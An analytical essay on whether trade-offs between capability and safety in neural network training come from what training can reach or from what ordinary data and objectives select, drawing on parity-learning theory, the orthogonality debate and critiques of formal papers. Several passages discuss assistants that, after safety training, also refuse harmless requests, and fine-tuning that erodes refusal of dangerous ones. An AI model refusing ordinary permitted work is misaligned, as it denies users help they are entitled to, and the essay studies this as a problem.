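# Reachability versus selection: two explanations for the link between capability and safety in neural network training

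## Two explanations for a link between capability and safety

Training a neural network to be more capable often changes how safely it behaves, and safety training often affects its capabilities. This link has two broad explanations. The reachability explanation is that the available training methods cannot produce certain combinations of capability and behaviour. The selection explanation is that these methods could produce those combinations, but the data and objectives developers ordinarily use rarely do.

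Suppose developers train a language-model assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and it begins to refuse harmless ones too. When they put more weight on safety, it becomes even less useful. Researchers have found this kind of trade-off on ToolEmu, a test for assistants that operate software tools. After several rounds, the developers may conclude that their methods cannot produce an assistant that is both helpful and safe, or they may suspect that their examples of refusal were crude and that better ones would have achieved both. The failed rounds are consistent with either explanation.

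Capability and a safety-relevant behaviour are coupled when training one changes the other. This coupling can depend heavily on the data. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested a language model that had acquired compassion towards animals in earlier training. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English test items. Its score fell to 35.7% after further training on a general helpfulness dataset, but was 65.2% after further training on code, a difference from the starting model that could easily be chance. So further training for usefulness did not always erode this model's compassion. The three scores don't show whether another helpfulness dataset would have left the compassion intact.

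Couplings also appear inside trained networks. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The sets of heads most involved in harmlessness, in helpfulness and in honesty overlapped substantially, and switching off the heads for one value also affected the other two. This is good evidence that the three values share components in the networks studied, though another training run might have arranged those components differently.

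### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins from initial weights, which a computer ordinarily draws at random, and changes them step by step. At each step a formula called the loss measures how badly the network's outputs match what the training data call for. The gradient is the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

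θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The rule uses only the slope at the current weights, so even if much better weights exist far away, training may not reach them.

Developers of language models usually train in stages. In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, the network generates outputs, a person or a program gives each one a reward, and the updates make highly rewarded outputs more probable.

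Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes training end at one of these solutions rather than another. The architecture, the initial weights and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) all contribute to it, and researchers disagree about which solutions it favours.

### Expressible, reachable and unselected

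A training setup T consists of an architecture, a rule for the initial weights, an optimizer, data, an objective and a compute budget. Two runs of one setup can still end differently, because the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the particular initial weights and the order of the data. A setup therefore has a spread of possible results, and the natural quantity to ask about is a probability:

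p_T(c, b) = the probability that a run of T yields capability of at least c together with behaviour b.

The pair (c, b) is the target combination. For the assistant, c might be scoring 80% on a set of office tasks, and b might be refusing 99% of a set of dangerous requests. The experimenter has to fix both tests beforehand, because a looser test raises the probability of meeting the target without any change in the network.

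- A target combination is expressible if some setting of the network's weights has it, whether or not training finds that setting.
- It is reachable, relative to a stated family of setups, if at least one setup T in the family gives p_T(c, b) ≥ ε, where ε is a small threshold.
- It is unselected if it is reachable by some setup in the family but the setup in ordinary use rarely produces it.

Suppose, for example, that ε is 1 in 100. The developers' ordinary setup produces a helpful and safe assistant in 1 run out of 1,000, and the same setup with rewritten refusal examples does so in 600. The combination of helpfulness and safety is then reachable in any family of setups that includes the one with rewritten examples, but the ordinary setup does not select it. If no setup in the family produced the combination in more than 1 in 100 runs, it would be unreachable for that family, though it might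 still be expressible.

The threshold has to be above zero because otherwise nearly everything expressible would count as reachable, making the term useless. Initial weights commonly come from a normal distribution, which gives every region of weight space some probability, however small. A capable and safe network could therefore in principle appear in the initial draw, before any training.

### Why the family matters

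The choice of family matters even more than the threshold. Let w be a setting of the weights that has the target combination. If the family allows hand-chosen initial weights, a developer can start at w and take no training steps. The run then succeeds with certainty, so every expressible combination is trivially reachable. If the family allows any loss, the developer can use the squared distance from w, ‖θ − w‖², and gradient descent with a suitable step size will converge to w from any starting point. Both methods require someone to have w already. To be informative, a family must exclude them by requiring an ordinary random start and a loss that scores what the network does. Pretrained weights can still be allowed, provided that the pretraining itself began from an ordinary start and counts as part of the setup.

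Three families cover most of what people mean when they call a trade-off unavoidable.

The seeds-only family holds everything fixed except the random seed. Asking about it amounts to asking whether the developers were unlucky.

The data-and-objectives family also allows changes to the examples, the rewards and the balance between helpfulness and safety in the loss. Most practical work on assistants falls within this family.

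The gradient-based family includes any gradient-based training that starts from ordinary initial weights and stays within a stated limit on computation. The architecture, optimizer and sequence of stages may vary.

Each family contains the one listed before it. A combination that is reachable with new seeds alone is therefore also reachable in the wider families, and one that no gradient-based training can reach is also unreachable in the narrower families. But a combination that is unreachable in a narrow family may be reachable in a wider one. For example, a developer who has rerun one recipe thirty times without success may be right that the recipe cannot produce the combination, even if different data would.

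*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows the difference between changing seeds and changing data, although it concerns only capability. The team took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% of the data from MMLU, most runs scored near zero because the models never learned to answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level. Someone who had made only a few runs at 5% might well have concluded that such a small model could not relearn the format, when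 the obstacle was the data mixture.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

The claim that a combination is unreachable for a family of setups is easier to disprove than to prove. It covers every setup in the family, so one verified success is a counterexample. Verifying a success means showing that the same network has both the capability and the behaviour, with tests broad enough to catch misconduct that only certain prompts bring out. A careful experimenter would also repeat the successful setup a few times to check that its probability of success is above the threshold.

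Failures can make unreachability more likely but cannot prove it. If a setup succeeds with probability p, then n runs in a row will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At the 95% level, twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, and eighty failures with a rate of up to just under 4%. These figures apply only to the setup that was run. The family of possible data and objectives is infinite, so experiments can never exhaust it, and only a proof could settle the question. Failures are stronger evidence when the attempts differed from one another and each had a fair chance of succeeding if success was possible.

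A failed training run also doesn't show why it failed. In another part of their study, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using hundreds of seeds. Networks with a single layer failed at the longer sums at every width the team tried, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had seen. With more layers, some seeds began to succeed. The one-layer networks may have failed because no setting of their weights can do the longer sums, which would make the skill inexpressible there, or because a suitable setting exists and training missed it, and the failed runs look the same in both cases.

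All of this applies both to combinations that people want, such as capable and safe, and to those they do not want, such as capable and harmful, though the stakes differ. A proof that no gradient-based training produces a capable and harmful network would be very reassuring, though a single such network would refute it. Learning that training merely does not select the harmful combination would be much less reassuring, because an accidental or malicious change to the data might then produce it.

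### From the orthogonality thesis to an engineering question

The question grew out of an older one about minds in general. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. He added in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary or human-respecting goal might be difficult in practice.

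Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise treats the thesis as claiming that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The thesis need not hold for every architecture or every way of building agents. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than its goal requires.

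One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the thesis is based on counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true, and a claim that no mind has it has that many chances to be false. Evidence about training setups is lopsided in the same way. But Yudkowsky admits that the argument is extremely generic, and it is weaker for training than it looks, because one shared obstacle can make a billion setups fail.

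Critics mostly dispute the step from which minds are possible to which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some advocates conflate the two. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory assumes intelligence and values are separate, whereas in living organisms they evolved together. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a highly intelligent mind with a trivial goal is logically possible but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would produce one. These objections concern which minds particular processes produce, rather than which can exist, and reachability and selection address the same question.

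Nate Showell made this change of subject explicit in *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, where he proposed starting from a specific goal and asking whether anyone could realistically build a general intelligence that has it. For narrow goals he tentatively answered no, because chess engines have stayed within chess and protein-folding models only fold proteins. He considered each such failure usually weak evidence, which seems right, since hardly anyone built those systems hoping for general intelligence. His further point, that language models do badly with images, is now out of date. The reframing is more valuable than the examples because developers can test it.

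Richard Ngo had reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, he took up a suggestion of Ben Garfinkel's and asked whether the process that makes a system intelligent can be separated from the process that gives it goals. He thought one should judge this "separately for each proposed process", which is the reason for stating a family. In a simple game-playing search, a programmer can reverse the sign of every outcome and get a program that is very good at losing. The chess computer Deep Blue would be harder to convert because its designers built chess-specific rules of thumb into the search. In ordinary machine learning, the data and objective shape ability and goals together. For a model that gets most of its ability from pretraining on text and its goals from later fine-tuning, Ngo thought a fairly clean separation was conceivable,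 but he called this an open empirical question.

The choice of reward can link an agent's capability to its goals. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, gave the example of training an agent to finish Minecraft by reinforcement learning. She wrote that rewarding only victory fails in practice, while rewarding exploration and resource gathering makes victory much more likely, even though these are different goals from winning. She concluded that some architecture may combine freely with any goal, but almost none in actual use do.

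Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two claims that are often confused under the name orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that one can build a general intelligence for any goal, while orthogonality at runtime means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals as it operates. A planner with a separate world model and reward function has the runtime kind, since a programmer can replace the reward function without changing the rest. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning lack it because their weights map situations directly to actions that suit one reward. This saves a great deal of computation but makes the system much less useful for any other reward. Reachability is a question about design. Even if a helpful assistant has no part that anyone could replace to make it safe, a different training run might have produced an assistant that was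 both helpful and safe.

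## What gradient-based training provably or practically fails to find

Some functions are easy for a neural network to express but practically impossible for gradient descent to learn. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of d bits, each either off (+1) or on (−1), and the label is the product of the bits in a hidden subset S of the positions. The label is therefore +1 when an even number of the bits in S are on and −1 when an odd number are. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the label of a new string.

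A small network can compute any parity. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes a known construction with a single hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The parity depends only on the sum of the bits in S, so the network only has to map that sum to +1 or −1, alternating as the sum increases. The examples also contain enough information to identify S, since Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, recovers it from a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

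Gradient descent can fail to learn functions that a network is able to express. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on randomly chosen parities on d bits. The networks had a hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to express every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

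### Why the gradient carries so little information

Suppose S contains 15 bits and the network has identified 14 of them. The missing bit is on half the time, so the network's predictions are right half the time, as if it had identified none. Learning by small improvements only works if some partial answers predict better than no answer, and for parity none of them do.

The mathematics makes this precise. Let p(x) be the output of a network with weights w, let h be the target function, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output p(x) with respect to w. For the loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², averaged over random inputs, the gradient is

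∇F_h(w) = E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly g correlates with h. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared correlations of g with all of them cannot add up to more than the mean squared size of g. Call a bound on that size G². If H is the set of candidate targets and |H| their number, the candidates share a total of at most G², and the average candidate gets at most G²/|H|. This gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proved:

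Var(H, F, w) ≤ G²/|H|

The variance here is the mean squared distance between the gradient for a randomly chosen target and the average gradient over all targets. The theorem requires the targets to be uncorrelated with one another and to have a mean square of at most 1. It covers the squared loss and, for targets that are always +1 or −1, common classification losses. It holds for any differentiable network, so a deeper or wider one can help only by raising G.

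With 30 bits there are 2^30 possible parities, just over a billion. The standard deviation of the gradient across these targets is then at most G/√(2^30) = G/32,768, so at any given setting of the weights the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the true one. In practice a developer estimates the gradient from a batch of m examples. If the gradients of single examples vary by about G, their average has an error of about G/√m. Reducing that error to G/32,768 takes about a billion examples per step, as many as there are different 30-bit strings, and each additional bit doubles the number.

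Small signals might accumulate over a long run, so a weak signal at each step is not enough to prove that the run fails. The usual proof therefore assumes that each gradient the learner receives has a tiny error. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) restates one such theorem, in which errors of order e^(−d/3) can keep any algorithm that makes polynomially many gradient queries (a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of d) from doing noticeably better than chance on a random parity. The paper also corrects an earlier statement of the theorem, because the proof works only if an adversary chooses the errors in certain ways. It therefore does not directly cover ordinary rounding.

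### How much depends on the initial weights

These theorems concern a parity drawn at random from a large family, so they leave open whether a network could learn one particular parity, such as the full parity over all d bits. Shoshani and Shamir addressed this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. Their loss is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one. They proved that for any fixed parity over a set S of bits, the loss very probably stays within exp(−|S|/18) of zero unless the number of steps or some other resource is exponentially large in |S|. The gradients are so small that the weights nearly follow a random walk.

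Some regions do have an informative gradient, but a random start almost never lands in one. Where a unit's weights are 1 on the bits in S and 0 elsewhere, for example, the signal shrinks only polynomially with |S|. The theorem's constants are also loose, so it is better evidence for how the difficulty grows than for the parity size at which it begins. For a network with 3,000 inputs and about as many units, trained for a million steps with noise of unit size, the theorem applies only to parities over more than 2,200 bits, whereas in experiments the difficulty begins at around 30.

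A different random initialization can remove the difficulty. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied the full parity and parities that omit only a few bits. A two-layer ReLU network learns these functions in polynomially many steps if its first-layer weights are random choices of +1 and −1 (a Rademacher initialization), but stays at chance if they are Gaussian. When every weight w_i is +1 or −1, the sum of the terms w_i x_i determines how many terms are −1, and therefore their product, which is the full parity up to a fixed sign. Every hidden unit thus receives a number that determines the parity, and the output layer only has to decode it.

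Abbe and his co-authors proved that this success survives Gaussian noise on the initial weights if the noise's standard deviation is of order 1/d, but not if it is a large enough constant. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 50-bit inputs, using seven random seeds for each setting. Some learning still occurred with noise of 0.1 or 0.2, but it disappeared at larger input sizes. Initial weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 did not work, nor did ±1 weights with a fraction set to zero. The proofs of failure cover only the correlation loss, but the experiments used a different loss and showed the same pattern.

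Both starts are random and contain no information about the training data, so whether an ordinary random start leads to the full parity depends on the distribution it is drawn from. The ±1 start helps only when S contains nearly all the bits.

### Abbe and Sandon's two results

With carefully designed initial weights, stochastic gradient descent can learn any class of functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. *On the universality of deep learning*, by Abbe and Sandon, shows this by constructing, for each such class, a network of polynomial size that trains to almost the same accuracy as that algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent here means updating the weights after every single example.

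The initial weights are the same whichever function in the class is the target, so they do not contain the answer. They make the network work like a small computer, in which some weights serve as memory and the rest of the network calculates, from the memory and the current example, what the memory should hold next. Abbe and Sandon designed the network so that the gradient step writes these new values into the memory. Such a network can learn parities by carrying out Gaussian elimination. The result does not require unlimited precision, since it holds even with errors of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at every step, where n is the number of inputs and t the number of steps.

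Their second result is a lower bound on the error of a trained network:

error ≥ ½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each update, and m is the number of fresh examples averaged at each step. J is the sum of the typical gradient sizes over a whole run on random labels. C, the cross-predictability, is the mean squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For random parities on n bits, C is 2^(−n), which is practically zero.

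The bound implies that a network trained on parity stays near chance, whatever its initial weights, if the noise shrinks no faster than polynomially in n, the gradients have a limited range, and the network size and number of steps are polynomial. The batch size must also be a large enough polynomial in n, or the batch must be the entire input distribution.

Both results can be true because of the condition on batch size. A single example gives one equation about S, and its gradient can carry that equation into a network built to store it. Averaging gradients over many examples cancels these details and leaves the nearly uninformative gradient described by the variance bound. Kim and Suzuki found a similar effect. Their guarantee of failure becomes stronger as the number of examples grows, because a very large sample resembles the whole distribution.

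Neither result settles what happens with small batches and an ordinary random start, which is how many people train networks, and the evidence for that case is experimental. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid, with each square black with probability one half. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed only slightly more than 169 examples, even if the label depended on an unknown subset of the squares. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a network has found the intended function.

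Ordinary networks do learn parities over a few bits. The variance bound is much weaker for these functions because there are fewer of them, with only 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50. Under the conditions of the lower bound, random parities over k bits are learnable if and only if k stays fixed as the input grows. Even then, the training procedure can matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a parity that a deep network cannot learn one layer at a time, because the gradient for the first layer contains no information about it. Networks with all layers trained together reached full accuracy within 20,000 steps on each of ten seeds.

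### Making parity learnable with intermediate steps

The most practical way around the barrier is to change the data. A teacher can add intermediate labels to the final one by splitting S into pairs and giving the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. Each step then depends on only two earlier values. In a 64-bit problem with 32 relevant bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets S, but only 2,016 possible pairs for a first-level step.

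In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network trained with intermediate labels learns parity over half of the input bits in polynomially many updates. Without those labels, full gradient descent needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base on 32-bit inputs. It learned the task easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

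Kim and Suzuki obtained a sharper result for a one-layer transformer trained on a chain of thought, a written-out series of intermediate results. With teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier steps during training when it predicts the next one, a single gradient update is enough. When a and b are the right pair for step m, the product of the three values is +1 in every example, so over 100,000 examples it adds up to 100,000. For a wrong pair, the +1s and −1s largely cancel, leaving a total in the hundreds. The gradient therefore points clearly to the right pair. Training is this fast partly because Kim and Suzuki built in a component that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only had to learn which positions to attend to.

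The experiments used less finely tuned training on 64-bit strings. With 32 relevant bits, a network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost at once. A network that generated its own chain and received corrections on every step got better at the steps but never got the answer right, because early mistakes corrupted all the later steps. Teacher forcing solved the problem, as did a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

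Under the conditions of the theorems, parity over many bits is unreachable for a family of setups that offers only inputs and final answers. It becomes reachable once the family includes intermediate labels. Wies and colleagues extended their proof to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, given a label for each step of the calculation. But somebody has to supply the labels, and for an unknown parity that person must already know S. The theorem doesn't help when nobody knows a correct procedure. Wies and colleagues also left open how few labels would be enough.

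### When rewarded behaviour never occurs

Reinforcement learning has a barrier of its own, which does not require a complicated target. The network learns from its own outputs, so behaviour that it never produces can never earn a reward. Suppose that an output y earns a reward R(y) of 1 if it shows the desired behaviour and 0 otherwise, and that the network currently shows the behaviour with probability p. The basic method estimates the gradient

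∇p = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the network produces y. Every output without the behaviour contributes zero. If no sampled output has it, the whole estimate is zero and the reward provides no direction at all.

Let p be one in a million and let the developers sample 100,000 outputs. The probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

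or about 9.5%. More than nine times out of ten, the developers would pay for 100,000 attempts and learn nothing from this reward. A 95% chance of a single sighting would take about three million attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Other rewards in the same training run could raise p by accident, or lower it further.

Demonstrations remove the barrier because they do not depend on the network producing the behaviour itself. A developer writes examples of the behaviour and trains the network to assign them a higher probability. In a network that chooses between the rare behaviour and everything else, one adjustable number z could set the behaviour's probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When p is about one in a million, the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is p(1 − p), also about one in a million. Training on a demonstration instead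 increases log p, whose slope is 1 − p, or almost 1, so the signal is about a million times stronger. If a few demonstrations raise p to one in a thousand, the next 100,000 attempts should include about 100 successes, and reinforcement learning can continue from there.

Intermediate rewards are another remedy, closely related to intermediate labels. If a network gets each of twenty steps right half the time, it completes all twenty about once in a million attempts. Rewarding each correct step gives it something to learn from in nearly every attempt. Wies and colleagues trace the idea to shaping in animal training, and the Minecraft example in the orthogonality debate also relied on it. However, extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward, so a developer has to choose them carefully.

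The barrier can hurt safety by keeping a developer from rewarding a good habit that the model never shows, such as volunteering that it has made a serious mistake, though people can easily write demonstrations of that habit. It can also help safety by keeping a harmful strategy from being rewarded during training, but only as long as the strategy stays rare.

### What a safety-relevant behaviour would have to be like

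The parity results would apply to a safety-relevant behaviour only if the correct rule were one of a very large number of candidates that are almost uncorrelated with one another, and if partly correct versions of the rule scored no better than chance. The training data would also have to lack intermediate steps leading to the rule, and the training would have to meet the results' conditions on noise, precision and batch size. Abbe and Sandon's lower bound holds for any initial weights, so it can also cover fine-tuning from a pretrained model, unlike the results that assume Gaussian initial weights.

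Familiar safety behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, seem to escape this barrier. Abbe and Sandon argued in 2018 that typical image and sound tasks probably do, because the functions people want to learn correlate with simple features. For example, the objects in a picture are related to whether it shows an outdoor scene, which is related to whether the top left corner is sky blue, and a random network can begin to pick up on that. Similarly, dangerous requests tend to contain certain words, so a crude rule based on those words predicts when to refuse better than guessing does. But correlation only helps training get started and doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. Abbe and Sandon also constructed classes of functions with considerable cross-predictability that no efficient algorithm can learn well.

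One could invent a safety rule that meets the conditions, such as requiring an assistant to refuse exactly those requests in which an odd number of some hidden set of 64 bits are on. A network could express this rule, but the parity barrier would apply to training on requests and correct responses alone. This would still not be a trade-off between capability and safety, because the rule would be just as hard to learn for an assistant with no other abilities. To support the reachability explanation, a proof would have to show that training can produce the capability and the behaviour separately, but not both in one network. None of the theorems above shows this, and none concerns a safety-relevant behaviour.

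The trade-offs that developers observe also look different from a parity failure. When a gradient carries no information about the target, performance stays at chance however long training continues. When an assistant learns to refuse dangerous requests and then refuses harmless ones as well, training has changed its behavior too much, and the variance bound does not explain why.

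## Formal arguments that capability works against safety

Some researchers have argued that capability and safety conflict without starting from a puzzle such as parity. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest claim, concluding that machine learning cannot produce a system that is both highly capable and safe. Two later papers make narrower claims, one about fine-tuning and the other about agents that use software tools.

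### Counting safe policies

A policy is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. Yao makes four assumptions about policies and risk. The first is that the system is expressive enough to compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs. The second is that it counts as safe only if no input makes it cause a catastrophe. The third is that a higher error rate never lowers the risk. The fourth is that society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful, so the acceptable error rate shrinks towards zero.

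Yao's counting argument is about policies that assign 0 or 1 to each possible input. With n input bits there are 2^n inputs, and so 2^(2^n) policies. Yao supposes that exactly one is perfectly safe, for example the policy that always outputs 0, so the safe fraction is 2^(−2^n). That is one in 65,536 for n = 4 and about one in 10^308 for n = 10. Since Yao treats n as a measure of capability, the safe fraction seems to shrink toward zero as systems become more capable.

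The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to every fully specified task. The function that outputs 1 only when all four bits are on is also one policy in 65,536, yet a single artificial neuron can learn it from the 16 labelled cases. Each labelled case pushes the weights towards the right output, so training does not draw policies at random. A policy's rarity is also of little use in predicting how hard it is to learn. On 30 bits, a typical parity function and the policy that always outputs 0 are equally rare, but ordinary networks learn the constant policy almost at once and fail to learn the parity function.

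A policy that always outputs 0 is also a strange model of a safe assistant, since it never does anything. Suppose instead that 1 means helping and 0 means refusing, and that 3 of the 16 possible requests are dangerous. Safety fixes only three outputs, which leaves 2^13 = 8,192 safe policies, or one in eight. Only one of these also helps with all 13 harmless requests, so the policy that is both safe and helpful is again one in 65,536, and 16 labelled examples are enough to specify it. Real developers can label only a tiny share of possible requests, so they depend on how training fills in the rest, which can't be inferred from the number of policies.

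Yao's central argument, the Enumeration Paradox, has a similar weakness. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but, according to Yao, making the result safe requires examples that only such a list could provide. This is a serious difficulty if a single error is unacceptable. If occasional errors are acceptable, the same argument would also rule out training a network to recognise cats, which works even though nobody can list the rules for it.

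### Volumes, paths and opposed gradients

Two further theorems are meant to show that training cannot find safe weights. The first is that safe settings have zero volume in weight space. Yao's proof gives each policy a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and calls the policy safe if its margin is above a threshold. But then a policy with twice the required margin stays safe under every sufficiently small change to the weights, so the safe settings around it fill a volume. The second theorem extends the result from perfect safety to small error rates, but its proof reverses a subset relation by treating the policies with at most 1% error as a subset of those with at most, say, 0.1%.

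Yao's own simulation also conflicts with the claim that safe policies have zero volume. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%, so random sampling would find one about every 270 attempts.

The second theorem states that a training path almost never meets the safe set. It takes as an axiom that paths starting outside a sufficiently thin set stay outside it, and so assumes most of its conclusion. Even where the axiom holds, it matters less than it seems to, because a path can get very close to a set without meeting it. For example, the loss x² + y² has its only minimum at (0, 0). A path that starts at (1, 1) and follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) never reaches the minimum exactly, but by time 5 it is less than 0.0001 away.

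Yao also claims that in highly capable systems the gradients for capability and safety generally point in opposing directions. The paper gives only a proof sketch, according to which capability comes from learning broad patterns, safety consists of sharp exceptions, and learning the patterns smooths the exceptions away. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the sketch never defines capability or safety as functions of the weights, so there are no gradients to compare. The appendix gives longer proofs of several other theorems, but not of this one.

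Opposed gradients would not make the combination of capability and safety unreachable. Suppose capability rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) and safety rises fastest in the direction (−0.5, 0.87), 120 degrees away. A small step along the first direction lowers safety, but a small step along their sum, (0.5, 0.87), raises both at about the same rate. Gradient-projection methods use the same fact. Every small step that improves one harms the other only when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

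The strongest of Yao's results concerns checking a policy, not training one. For any logical formula, it is possible to build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. Proving that the policy is always safe then means proving that the formula is always true, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. This hardly matters for a modest standard, because if an assistant refuses all of 299 randomly chosen dangerous requests, that is enough to show, at the 95% level, that it refuses at least 99% of such requests. Showing that it fails no more than once in a billion requests would take about three billion such tests. A developer might therefore train a system that meets a very strict standard and be unable to confirm it, which would make a counterexample to unreachability hard to recognise.

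*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts Yao's results as proved but disputes their source. It attributes the difficulty to keeping the specification of safe behaviour fixed, and leaves open whether a specification that can change would escape the limits on verification. The errors in Yao's proofs are a more basic problem. Neither the count nor the geometry supports Yao's conclusion about reachability.

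### A quartic law for the loss of safety

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless material, such as school mathematics, can make it comply with dangerous requests. If safety depends on 10 directions in the weight space of a model with a billion weights, a random update should barely affect it, because only about a hundred-millionth of the update's squared length would lie in those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning reaches these directions because its path bends.

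They begin by assuming that the original model behaves exactly as its developers want. Its safety loss is then at a minimum and, near that minimum, grows roughly with the square of any movement in a sensitive direction. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker local one. They add three conditions:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. The measure is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter the model's output probabilities.
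- At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss nevertheless turns the path towards them, with a strength of at least γ.

A model with two weights shows how the conditions work together. Let x be the sensitive weight and y the other, both starting at zero. The safety loss is ½kx², and the fine-tuning loss is −y − cxy, where k and c are positive constants. At first only y moves, because changing x alone does nothing for the task. As y grows, the term cxy makes a larger x useful too. After a short time t, y is about t and x about ct²/2, so the safety loss is

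½k(ct²/2)² = kc²t⁴/8

Here γ equals c√k, so the loss is γ²t⁴/8, where t is the training time. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by sixteen. Springer and colleagues think this quartic law explains why safety can seem to fail suddenly.

The general proof has a gap. Outside this example, the safety loss is only approximately quadratic, and the approximation error can be as large as a multiple of t³. The proof subtracts this error from a term in t⁴. When t is small, the error can exceed that term, so the lower bound on the damage can be negative, and a negative bound doesn't show that any damage occurs.

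A small change to the example shows why the gap matters. Suppose the safety loss is ½k(x − cy²/2)² instead. The sensitivity at the starting point is the same, and all three conditions still hold with the same γ. But the safe settings now lie along a curve, and the fine-tuning path follows it almost exactly, so the damage grows only as t⁸. The quartic law therefore describes one way safety can erode, and it needs a further assumption about how the safe region bends.

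Where the law does hold, it describes only the path of ordinary fine-tuning, and other training could end elsewhere. In the original example with k = 100 and c = 0.2, training until t = 1 ends near x = 0.10 and y = 1.01, with a safety loss of about 0.5. If the developer holds x at zero, training ends at y = 1 with no safety loss. The fine-tuning loss is then −1.00 instead of −1.03, and slightly longer training makes up the difference. Gradient descent can therefore reach weights that are both safe and capable in this example, but the usual objective, which has no safety term, does not select them.

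Springer and colleagues describe fragility as an intrinsic property of fine-tuning that better data cannot fix. They also call for methods that track the sensitive directions and limit movement along them, which would be pointless if training could not reach weights that are both safe and capable. Their theorem covers only a short initial period of training on the fine-tuning loss alone, so it does not rule out preserving safety with an objective that also rewards it.

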